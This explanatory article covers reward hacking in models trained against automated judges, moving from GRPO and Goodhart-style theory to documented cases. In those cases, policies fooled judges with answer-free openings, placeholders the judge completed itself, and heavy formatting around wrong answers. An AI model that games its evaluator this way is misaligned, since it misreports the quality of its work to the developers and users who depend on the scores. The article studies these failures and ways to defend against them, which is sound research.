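# Reward hacking when generative models are trained against automated judges, and what listing defects does to it

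## What is training against an automated judge?

Training against an automated judge is a form of reinforcement learning in which one model, the *judge*, scores the outputs of another, the *policy* (or *generator*), and training uses the scores to update the policy. Developers use it on models that write text or produce images, after those models have learned the basics from existing data. The judge's scores are sometimes wrong, and training raises them whether or not the outputs get better, so the policy can end up producing bad work that scores well. Researchers call this failure *reward hacking*.

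### The training loop

The policy receives a prompt and produces several outputs, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The judge scores each output. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes the update as the product of the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make an output more likely and a number for how good that output was. A positive number moves the policy towards the output, a negative one moves it away, and zero leaves it where it was. The policy is never shown a better answer, so everything it learns about quality comes through this number.

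A program can grade some tasks without a judge, by running unit tests on code or comparing the answer to a sum with an answer key. Medical advice, stories and pictures have no such key. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) studies virtual try-on, where a model takes a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment and generates a photograph of the person wearing it. There is no one correct picture, because the cloth can drape in many ways and the light can vary, but a sleeve of the wrong length still makes the result useless to a shopper.

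In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply the data by choosing between outputs. This is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a preference from a strong model costs less than a cent.

A judge may be a reward model, which has learned to predict people's choices, or a general-purpose language model with written scoring instructions. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that both do the same job as the automatic metrics researchers have long used to evaluate text, which is to score how good a piece of content is. Training on such scores also caused problems before today's judges existed. Researchers rewarded early translation and summarisation systems for the number of words their output shared with a reference text, and some systems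 learned to write clumsy sentences that contained the right words.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A widely used method for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each output with the others that the policy produced for the same prompt. The comparison gives the output's *advantage*:

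advantage = (reward of the output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a group of four outputs has rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the first two outputs more likely and the last two less likely, and it pushes about three times as hard on the first and last outputs as on the middle two.

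The policy learns only from differences in reward within the group. Adding 0.1 to every reward would leave the advantages unchanged. If the rewards differ, the best of the four outputs gets a positive advantage and the worst gets a negative one, even when all four are dreadful or all four are excellent. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

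When a group's scores are nearly uniform, dividing by the standard deviation makes trivial differences count as much as large ones, even if they come only from the judge's inconsistency. Rewards of 0.603, 0.601, 0.599 and 0.597 give exactly the same advantages as the first example, although the judge scored the outputs almost equally. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to groups with little spread.

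A mistake in scoring one output also changes the advantages of the others. Suppose the judge wrongly gives the worst output in the first example 1.0 instead of 0.3. The mean rises to 0.775, and the advantages become about +0.65, −0.39, −1.43 and +1.17. The update now pushes the model strongly toward the worst output and away from the second-best one, whose own score did not change. This is a *rank inversion*, in which a worse output gets a higher reward than a better one in the same group. It is more harmful than scoring every output too high or too low.

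Image generators can go through the same loop once their sampling is random. A flow-matching model, a common type, turns noise into a picture through a fixed series of small steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added randomness to these steps so that the update has varied pictures and probabilities to use. The judge scores only the finished picture, and in the standard version every step that led to it receives the same advantage (*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li, 2026).

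### What the judge returns

A judge's output can take several forms, which a single picture can illustrate. One garment in the try-on experiment was a brown dress of sheer tulle with long see-through sleeves, a high neckline and a layered, floor-length skirt. Suppose the policy generates a picture with the right colour, neckline and skirt but leaves the woman's arms bare.

In *direct scoring*, the judge gives one overall number. Ikezogwo and colleagues wrote instructions that divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands: 0.8 and above for strong results with minor flaws, 0.5 to 0.8 for mixed quality, 0.2 to 0.5 for serious errors, and below 0.2 for failure. The picture with bare arms and a picture with perfect sleeves but a distorted face might both get 0.45, and the score alone wouldn't show which defect each one had.

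A judge that makes a *pairwise choice* compares two pictures and picks the better one or declares a tie. The bare-armed picture should lose to one with sleeves and beat one in which the dress has turned into trousers. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) applies pairwise preferences to the training of image generators. Counting wins is a simple way to turn choices into a reward, so a picture that wins two of its three comparisons gets 0.67. The judge doesn't have to keep a numerical scale consistent, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, and twelve pictures make 66 pairs.

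A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose the rubric for this dress has four items: long sleeves (weight 5), a floor-length skirt (5), a high neckline (4) and shadows that match the photograph (2). The bare-armed picture fails only the first item, so its reward is 11/16, or 0.69. If the judge is strict about length, a picture whose sleeves stop just short of the wrist gets the same reward. Rubrics are also common for text, where an item might require a reply to name exactly five museum artefacts because the user asked for five.

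Under *explicit error counting* (EEC), the judge writes a list of defects, and a formula turns the list into a reward. For this picture, it might list "long sleeves missing, major" and "skirt looks flat, minor". The judge gives no overall verdict, so the reward depends on which defects it writes down and how it divides them into entries.

Finally, the judge can give a *score for each aspect* of the picture. Ikezogwo and colleagues used five: whether the garment transferred correctly, whether its colour, pattern and texture were preserved, realism, lighting, and whether the person and background stayed the same. The reward is the average. They call their version *implicit error counting* (IEC), because they instruct the judge to count defects internally and output only the scores, with a short note for human readers. In one group from their training records, pictures of this dress with sleeves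 got 0.90 for garment transfer, and pictures without sleeves got 0.60 to 0.65. If the other four aspects are at 0.90, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06. That difference can still be enough for GRPO training, as long as the pictures in the group differ in little else.

### Proxy rewards and over-optimisation

Whatever the form, the training loop ends up with a single number for each output. This number is the *proxy reward*, the score that training raises in place of the quality that people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy as misspecified when it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective would. This definition suits GRPO well, since GRPO uses only the order and relative spacing of scores within a group.

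Reward hacking here means raising the proxy reward with outputs that lack the quality the reward is meant to measure. Some authors use a stricter definition, cited by Wang and colleagues, under which optimising the proxy must reduce expected performance on the true objective. The looser definition also covers a policy that gains reward while its real quality stays flat. Neither definition requires the policy to intend this.

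*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while real quality stalls or falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy really does get better at earning the judge's score, but that score no longer reflects the goal. Testing on fresh prompts with the same judge will therefore not reveal the problem. Lambert connects it with Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

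Developers therefore check progress with a *reference judge*, a stronger or independent judge whose scores are not used to update the model. Ikezogwo and colleagues trained against GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and evaluated the results with the larger GPT-5. Two models from one company may well share blind spots, so they repeated part of the evaluation with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model from a different family. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but if a reference judge rewards the same flaw as the training judge, both will score reward hacking as improvement.

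Another quantity to watch is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. For a trained policy P and a starting policy Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible outputs, and it is zero when nothing has changed. If a model that gave two replies equally often now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near a model already known to be sensible, though Lambert notes that this penalty has become less common in training for reasoning. The KL divergence doesn't show whether the policy has improved, since a policy that has learned to flatter the judge can be as far from its starting point as one that has learned to write better.

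### Bias, noise and omission

A proxy reward can go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies.

*Bias* means that the judge reliably prefers the wrong thing. Ikezogwo and colleagues found that the policy they trained by direct scoring tended towards saturated colours and strong contrast, which make a striking picture but misrepresent the garment. A bias pushes in the same direction in every group, so its effect builds up during training, and scoring again with the same judge does not help. Wang and colleagues point out that when the judge is a language model, the reward inherits that model's blind spots.

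*Noise* means that the judge gives similar outputs different scores. In a training group for the tulle dress, the judge that listed defects found none in a picture without sleeves but two in a better picture with sleeves. The authors attribute this to chance in which defects the judge listed. Purely random errors have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel over many groups, though they waste training and can make it unstable. Averaging repeated scores or setting the judge's sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) to zero reduces these errors but doesn't remove bias.

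*Omission* means that the judge's instructions leave out something that matters. If a rubric for the dress has no item about sleeves, and the judge applies it literally, two pictures that differ only in their sleeves get the same reward and the same advantage. Training then does nothing to preserve the sleeves, even if the judge answers every item correctly and consistently. If leaving the sleeves off makes the other items easier to pass, training will favour bare arms.

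Any of these causes can produce the same visible failure. When a sleeveless picture gets a high reward, a good first test is to score it again several times. If the verdict changes, there is noise. If it does not, the next step is to check whether the judge's instructions mention sleeves. If they do and the judge still passes the picture every time, the judge is biased, at least for pictures of that kind.

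Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while preference data from models is low in noise and high in bias. The warning about bias is fair, but a model's judgments can still be noisy in some forms of output. When the try-on judge, a language model, had to write out defects, its counts for eight pictures of one dress ranged from 0 to 17.

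## Why does raising a judge's score bring out the judge's errors?

An output can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Training makes both kinds of output more likely, so overrated outputs tend to become more common as scores rise. A judge whose errors average zero on a model's outputs before training can therefore greatly overrate its outputs after training.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated the idea in 1975, about monetary policy, and Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in the 1990s. Taken literally, the law is too broad, because some measures remain useful as targets. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which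 it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

### Picking the best of sixteen

Selection alone produces the effect, without any training. Suppose a policy writes 16 replies to a prompt and a developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. Let the score be the sum of two independent parts:

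score = quality + error

Quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, the judge's score, has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the expected winning score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, whereas a perfect judge would pick a reply with an expected quality of about 1.77.

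Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For independent normal variables with mean zero,

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error had three times the variance of quality, quality would make up only a quarter of the winning score. Quality would still rise with the score, so errors of this kind make selection less efficient but not harmful. When error and quality have equal variance, the best of 100 replies chosen by the flawed judge has an expected quality of 1.77, the same as the best of 16 chosen by a perfect one.

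If the judge's error is noise rather than bias, repeated scoring recovers part of the loss. Averaging four separate scores for each reply cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises quality's share of the winning score from 50% to 80%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that even when quality and error are correlated, expected quality grows in proportion to the score if the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error. Under these conditions, if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, something other than the correlation must be the cause.

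### When errors have heavier tails than quality

Huge errors are far more likely under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a normal one. A variable X is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, and about one draw in a thousand from it exceeds 10. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. If errors follow this t distribution and quality follows the standard normal, practically every score far above 10 comes from a large error.

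*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that very strict selection on a judge's score can gain nothing in quality. The proof assumes that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite mean, and that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above). It also assumes that for some p greater than 1, the ratio t^p × P(quality > t) ÷ P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. Under these assumptions, as the developer raises the score threshold, the expected quality of the outputs above it approaches the average for all outputs.

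A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, but it may not prevent this, because a policy can raise its average score by producing very rare outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance that the starting policy's score exceeds t is 1/t³, and a new policy scores above 1,000 on 0.5% of its outputs but otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by more than 5, with a KL divergence of only 0.07. If it instead scores above a million on 0.0005% of its outputs, the average again rises by more than 5, and the KL divergence is about 0.00014.

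Even with a KL penalty, the gain in quality can vanish if quality is light-tailed, the judge's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, and the penalty is strong enough to keep the KL divergence close to zero. A divergence that small can barely change light-tailed quality, but it can raise a heavy-tailed proxy reward without limit. The result holds even if quality and error are not independent. It proves that policies with high proxy reward and almost no gain in quality exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to let the divergence grow, which leaves room for real gains in quality.

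The theorem does not apply literally to a language-model judge that scores from 0 to 1, because a bounded score has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models whose scores have no fixed limits, and even those looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence above 13.

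The assumption of independence, under which light-tailed errors are harmless, fits a judge much less well. A biased judge overrates particular kinds of output, and those may be worse than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* contains a counterexample in which the judge makes no errors on very good or very bad outputs. On outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the very highest scores go to middling outputs, because a large error is far more common than a truly exceptional output. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting quality at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling band, but either way quality stops rising.)

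A score with a ceiling can fail in the same way. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a worthless trick that the judge always scores 1.0, while outputs without it never score above 0.95. Best-of-16 sampling picks the trick 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 63%, and best-of-5,000 99%. Under GRPO with groups of 16, the trick appears in about one group in 60. In those groups it gets the highest advantage, so the update makes it more likely to appear in later groups.

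*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small example with bounded scores, in which the judge overrates rare, poor outputs. As the KL penalty weakened, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. When the judge instead overrated an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start.

### Why no imperfect judge is safe for every policy

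Could a judge be good enough that the course of training doesn't matter? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the question precise. Write J for a policy's expected reward. A proxy reward is *hackable* with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ would then look like progress and make things worse.

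Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising it can never lower the true total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. An incomplete reward is safe here only if the rooms it omits are together worth no more than any single room it includes.

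Language models sample their outputs, which makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose three possible replies have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a judge scores them 0, 0.6 and 1, which puts them in the right order. One policy always gives the middle reply. Another gives the best reply 55% of the time and the worst reply 45% of the time. The first policy gets a higher average score from the judge, 0.6 against 0.55, even though its true average quality is lower, 0.5 against 0.55.

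The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action, so if two rewards rank policies differently, some small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. However, for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

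The assumption about probabilities fits language models and image generators well, but the definition is very strict. One reversal makes a judge hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem does show that the judge alone cannot guarantee safety, which has to depend partly on which policies training can reach and on how hard it optimises.

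### The rise and fall measured with a gold model

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a model's replies throughout training. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train and validate proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

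The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted were:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero by definition. The coefficient α governs the early gain and β the later loss. With illustrative values of 1 and 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, and returns to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

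Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy.

Independent normal errors are harmless, so they don't explain why quality fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the *extremal* kind of Goodhart effect, one of four categories they take from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). In this kind, outputs move outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For instance, longer answers may be better among ordinary replies but stop being better once replies are very long. In the *regressional* kind, selection picks up random error, as in the best-of-16 example. In the *causal* kind, a feature goes along with quality without producing it, and in the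 *adversarial* kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors were not independent of quality, which is compatible with the extremal explanation. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial manipulation and warned that the curves might break down for stronger ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The problem therefore persists even without an explicit judge.

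Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The sensible limit on K thus grows with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to it. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the square root rests partly on the theory and on the larger proxies. The pattern survived when random noise changed a third of the labels.

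These formulas indicate little more than the shape of the curve for a language-model judge that works from written instructions, because such a judge has no obvious M and nobody knows its α and β in advance. Both studies also leave out a second gap, between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models omissions using a world with several attributes, all of which a person values. The machine's objective covers only some of them. The attributes draw on a shared budget, so once it is fully used, one can rise only if another falls.

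Here is a two-attribute version of an example in their paper. Let quality be a + b, where a and b are at least zero and a² + b² ≤ 100. The objective includes only a. Training starts at a = 2 and moves along the boundary a² + b² = 100.

| Listed attribute a | Omitted attribute b | Quality a + b |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

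The proxy reward rises throughout, but quality peaks in the middle and ends below its starting point. At first, giving up a little b increases a by a lot, but by the end even a large sacrifice of b barely increases a.

Their first theorem shows that if optimisation settles anywhere, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Their second, stronger theorem has two conditions: any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, fully optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The first condition holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately and each yields less and less benefit for the resources it uses.

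This is the theoretical reason to distrust any incomplete list of criteria or defects. Effort spent on the listed items can produce the defects that the list omits. Wang and colleagues make the related point that if a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score, training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. Experiments with rubrics, described in a later section, show omissions of this kind in practice.

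Economists had already studied the problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. If a job has several parts, a bonus for the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers who are paid by test results may put less effort into whatever the tests don't cover.

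When applied to judges of text or images, the model's assumption of a shared budget is realistic if a reply has a word limit, since each added fact leaves less room for explanation. It is less realistic when attributes improve together, as when better rendering of cloth helps both texture and realism. The prediction of unlimited loss is also too strong for most outputs. The worst that can happen to a sleeve in an image is that it is missing, though that may still matter a lot to a shopper. The result does not favour an overall score over a list, because a judge that gives one number can also neglect an attribute, and the neglect is harder to see.

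Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two ways to use an incomplete objective safely. It is safe if the omitted attributes stay fixed while the others improve. It can also work if people keep revising it so that it always covers the attributes where the next improvement is worth most for the resources it uses. In the table, that means rewarding a until the two attributes are equal and then stopping. This second approach assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources, and that people can check and revise faster than it does damage.

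### When an imperfect judge is safe to optimise

Training against a flawed judge can still be useful. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge mainly has to be right about the best outputs. If training with a KL penalty of weight β reaches its optimum, it multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). With β at 0.1, the factor for an output scored 1.0 is 148 times the factor for one scored 0.5, so mistakes among low scores hardly matter. In the paper's calculations, a judge that ranked only the top 10% of outputs correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. A judge that reversed the order at the top looked acceptable at first but failed as the divergence grew.

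Their proof assumes that equally good outputs always get equal scores. A trick that lifts some bad outputs to the top breaks this assumption. The condition may also be hard to meet when many outputs score near the maximum, which *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats as the bounded equivalent of a heavy tail.

Another option is to limit how far the policy moves. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the definition by Skalse and colleagues rules out practically every real proxy. Theirs asks only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of the starting policy. Hacking occurs when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward if the penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for a single choice of output is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q over all outputs. A standard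 inequality shows why this helps:

gain in quality ≥ gain in score − standard deviation of the error × √χ²

The standard deviation here is taken over the starting policy's outputs. The χ² divergence grows much more than KL when a policy makes very rare outputs common. For the policy described earlier, which gets scores above 1,000 in 0.5% of its outputs, the KL divergence is 0.07 and the χ² divergence is about 25,000. Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² penalties in several environments, including training on human feedback, and often got a higher true reward than with KL penalties. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that in simulations with heavy-tailed rewards, the gold reward rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but rose steadily under a related family of stricter penalties.

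However, the inequality guarantees improvement only for small moves. The χ² divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so at a KL divergence of 5 the inequality subtracts at least 12 standard deviations of the judge's error. If the judge scores from 0 to 1 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.1, that is more than any possible gain. Training may still improve the policy at that distance, but the inequality no longer guarantees it.

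Stopping early has a similar drawback. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a cautious stopping rule that prevented any decline in all its experiments but lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Later sections discuss rewards that err on the low side when the judge's score is uncertain.

A developer can also repair the judge before optimising against it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines how to use a limited number of true labels for this, and finds that the choice of outputs to label affects how much quality is lost. If the judge's worst mistakes are among rare outputs with high scores, labelling only typical outputs of the starting policy is a poor choice, because the sample will contain few of those mistakes.

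## How have language models fooled the judges that train them?

Language models in training have earned high scores from their judges with opening lines with no answer after them, placeholders, heavy formatting and refusals based on invented rules. False positives (bad responses that the judge accepts) were not rare, even though most of these judges had a correct answer to compare with the model's response.

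### Openings without an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found the problem when a training run collapsed. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and their judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The judge received a question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and answered YES or NO. Each YES earned a reward of 1. The run used REINFORCE, an older method than GRPO, with a small KL penalty.

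During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the KL divergence surged. The researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only the same two-word heading, of the kind that introduces a worked solution. Nearly all its other responses were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges ten empty responses to questions from five benchmarks. Some were openings like those above, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on average, and its highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

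| Judge | Average accepted (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to grade on 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated solutions added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The last row is the researchers' own remedy. They took 20,000 solutions written by a model, cut each one down to its first sentence, labelled it wrong and added it to an existing set of training examples for judges. They made sure that none of the ten test responses was in the set. The retrained judge accepted almost no empty responses and agreed with human graders about as well as the judge in the row above. That judge, though, had already cut the average to 1.1% without the truncated solutions, so ordinary training in grading may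 account for most of the improvement. (Both trained judges also used a different prompt from the general-purpose models.)

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Zhao and colleagues tested their judge only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against it. A policy in training can generate thousands of responses that no one thought to put in the test.

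Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, found that open judges still accept some short strings that contain no answer. These judges include Qwen3-30B, a generation newer than Zhao's judge. The same weakness appears during training. Gupta and Joshi report ten runs on competition mathematics problems that differed only in their random seed, of which five collapsed, mostly to empty responses. Retraining the judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but another search found new strings that retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. These experiments used open models, so they don't measure how often the strongest closed models of 2026 fail.

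Large judges can accept a response that contains no answer, even when they have been given the right one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's response. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the 72B judge's false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. On a set of more open questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, so either the explanation is incomplete or the judge can sometimes work out the question from the reference answer.

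Extra deliberation did not reliably fix the judges' errors, which were systematic rather than random. When the researchers asked the 72B judge to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, its average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51%, but its rate on GSM8K rose from 88% to 96%. The smaller 7B judge's rate rose from 13% to 40%.

### Placeholders that the judge filled in

A judge that supplies the missing answer also caused trouble in a project on scientific ideas. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy built on Qwen2.5-14B to read a research question taken from a published paper and propose a method for tackling it. The judge, another language model, compared the proposal with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the central method matched and 0 if it didn't.

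In some runs the policy learned to write placeholders, phrases that mark where an idea should go without giving one. The judge had both the question and the abstract in its prompt, and it wrote out the missing idea in its reasoning. It then compared this idea with the abstract, found a close match and awarded 1, even though the policy had not supplied the idea.

The researchers discovered this by reading outputs during training. They also found more ordinary exploits, such as very long proposals, irrelevant detail and ideas too vague to assess. The training method can explain the placeholders without any intention, although the researchers describe them as intentional. If one proposal in a group of eight contains a placeholder by chance, it might get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. Under Dr. GRPO, the variant Salimi and colleagues used, the advantages are then +0.875 for that proposal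 and −0.125 for each of the others, so the update favours the placeholder.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge. To compare these prompts, they collected 177 proposals from several training runs, together with the questions and abstracts, and had seven experts label each proposal by majority vote. Their original judge had a precision of 0.85, so 15% of the proposals it rewarded did not deserve the reward. Their final system, in which two models debate the match and a third decides, reached a precision of 1.00.

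A perfect result on 177 examples is weaker evidence than it sounds. A judge that accepts 100 proposals without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 3%. More importantly, the examples came from policies trained against other judges, so they show only that the new judge rejects exploits the researchers had already seen. A policy trained against the new judge may find different ones. Precision also doesn't count the good ideas that the judge rejects.

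### Confident formatting around wrong answers

In *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), the exploit appeared in only one of 16 training runs. Su was studying how to combine rewards when teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. In the affected run, Su trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the response correct.

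GPT-4o was also the judge for SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions on which the policy had never trained. Little happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of SimpleQA responses judged correct rose from about 5% to about 95%, which would be an extraordinary gain in general knowledge if the judgments were accurate.

At the end of training, Su checked whether the model's responses to 150 SimpleQA questions contained the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer. About 85% of the accepted ones did not. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the "correct" responses, but its table shows it is a share of all responses.) Before training, 8.0% of responses had contained the reference answer, so the model had learned no new facts. Su doesn't explain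 why GPT-4o accepted 31% of responses in the final check when the training curve had reached 95%.

Noise in the judge's grading was not the cause. Su ran the judge five times on the same responses, and it accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time. At least 95% of the responses received the same grade in every run.

The trained policy's responses were longer and more elaborately formatted than those from the other runs. On HotpotQA, 59% had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A section of invented background information appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

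To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses with headers and bullet points while keeping the answers the same. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers and that the hacking policy had already fully exploited this preference. The results support the claim about the hacking policy less well, because the same rewriting raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points, nearly as much as the untrained model's, although its HotpotQA score fell by 4.

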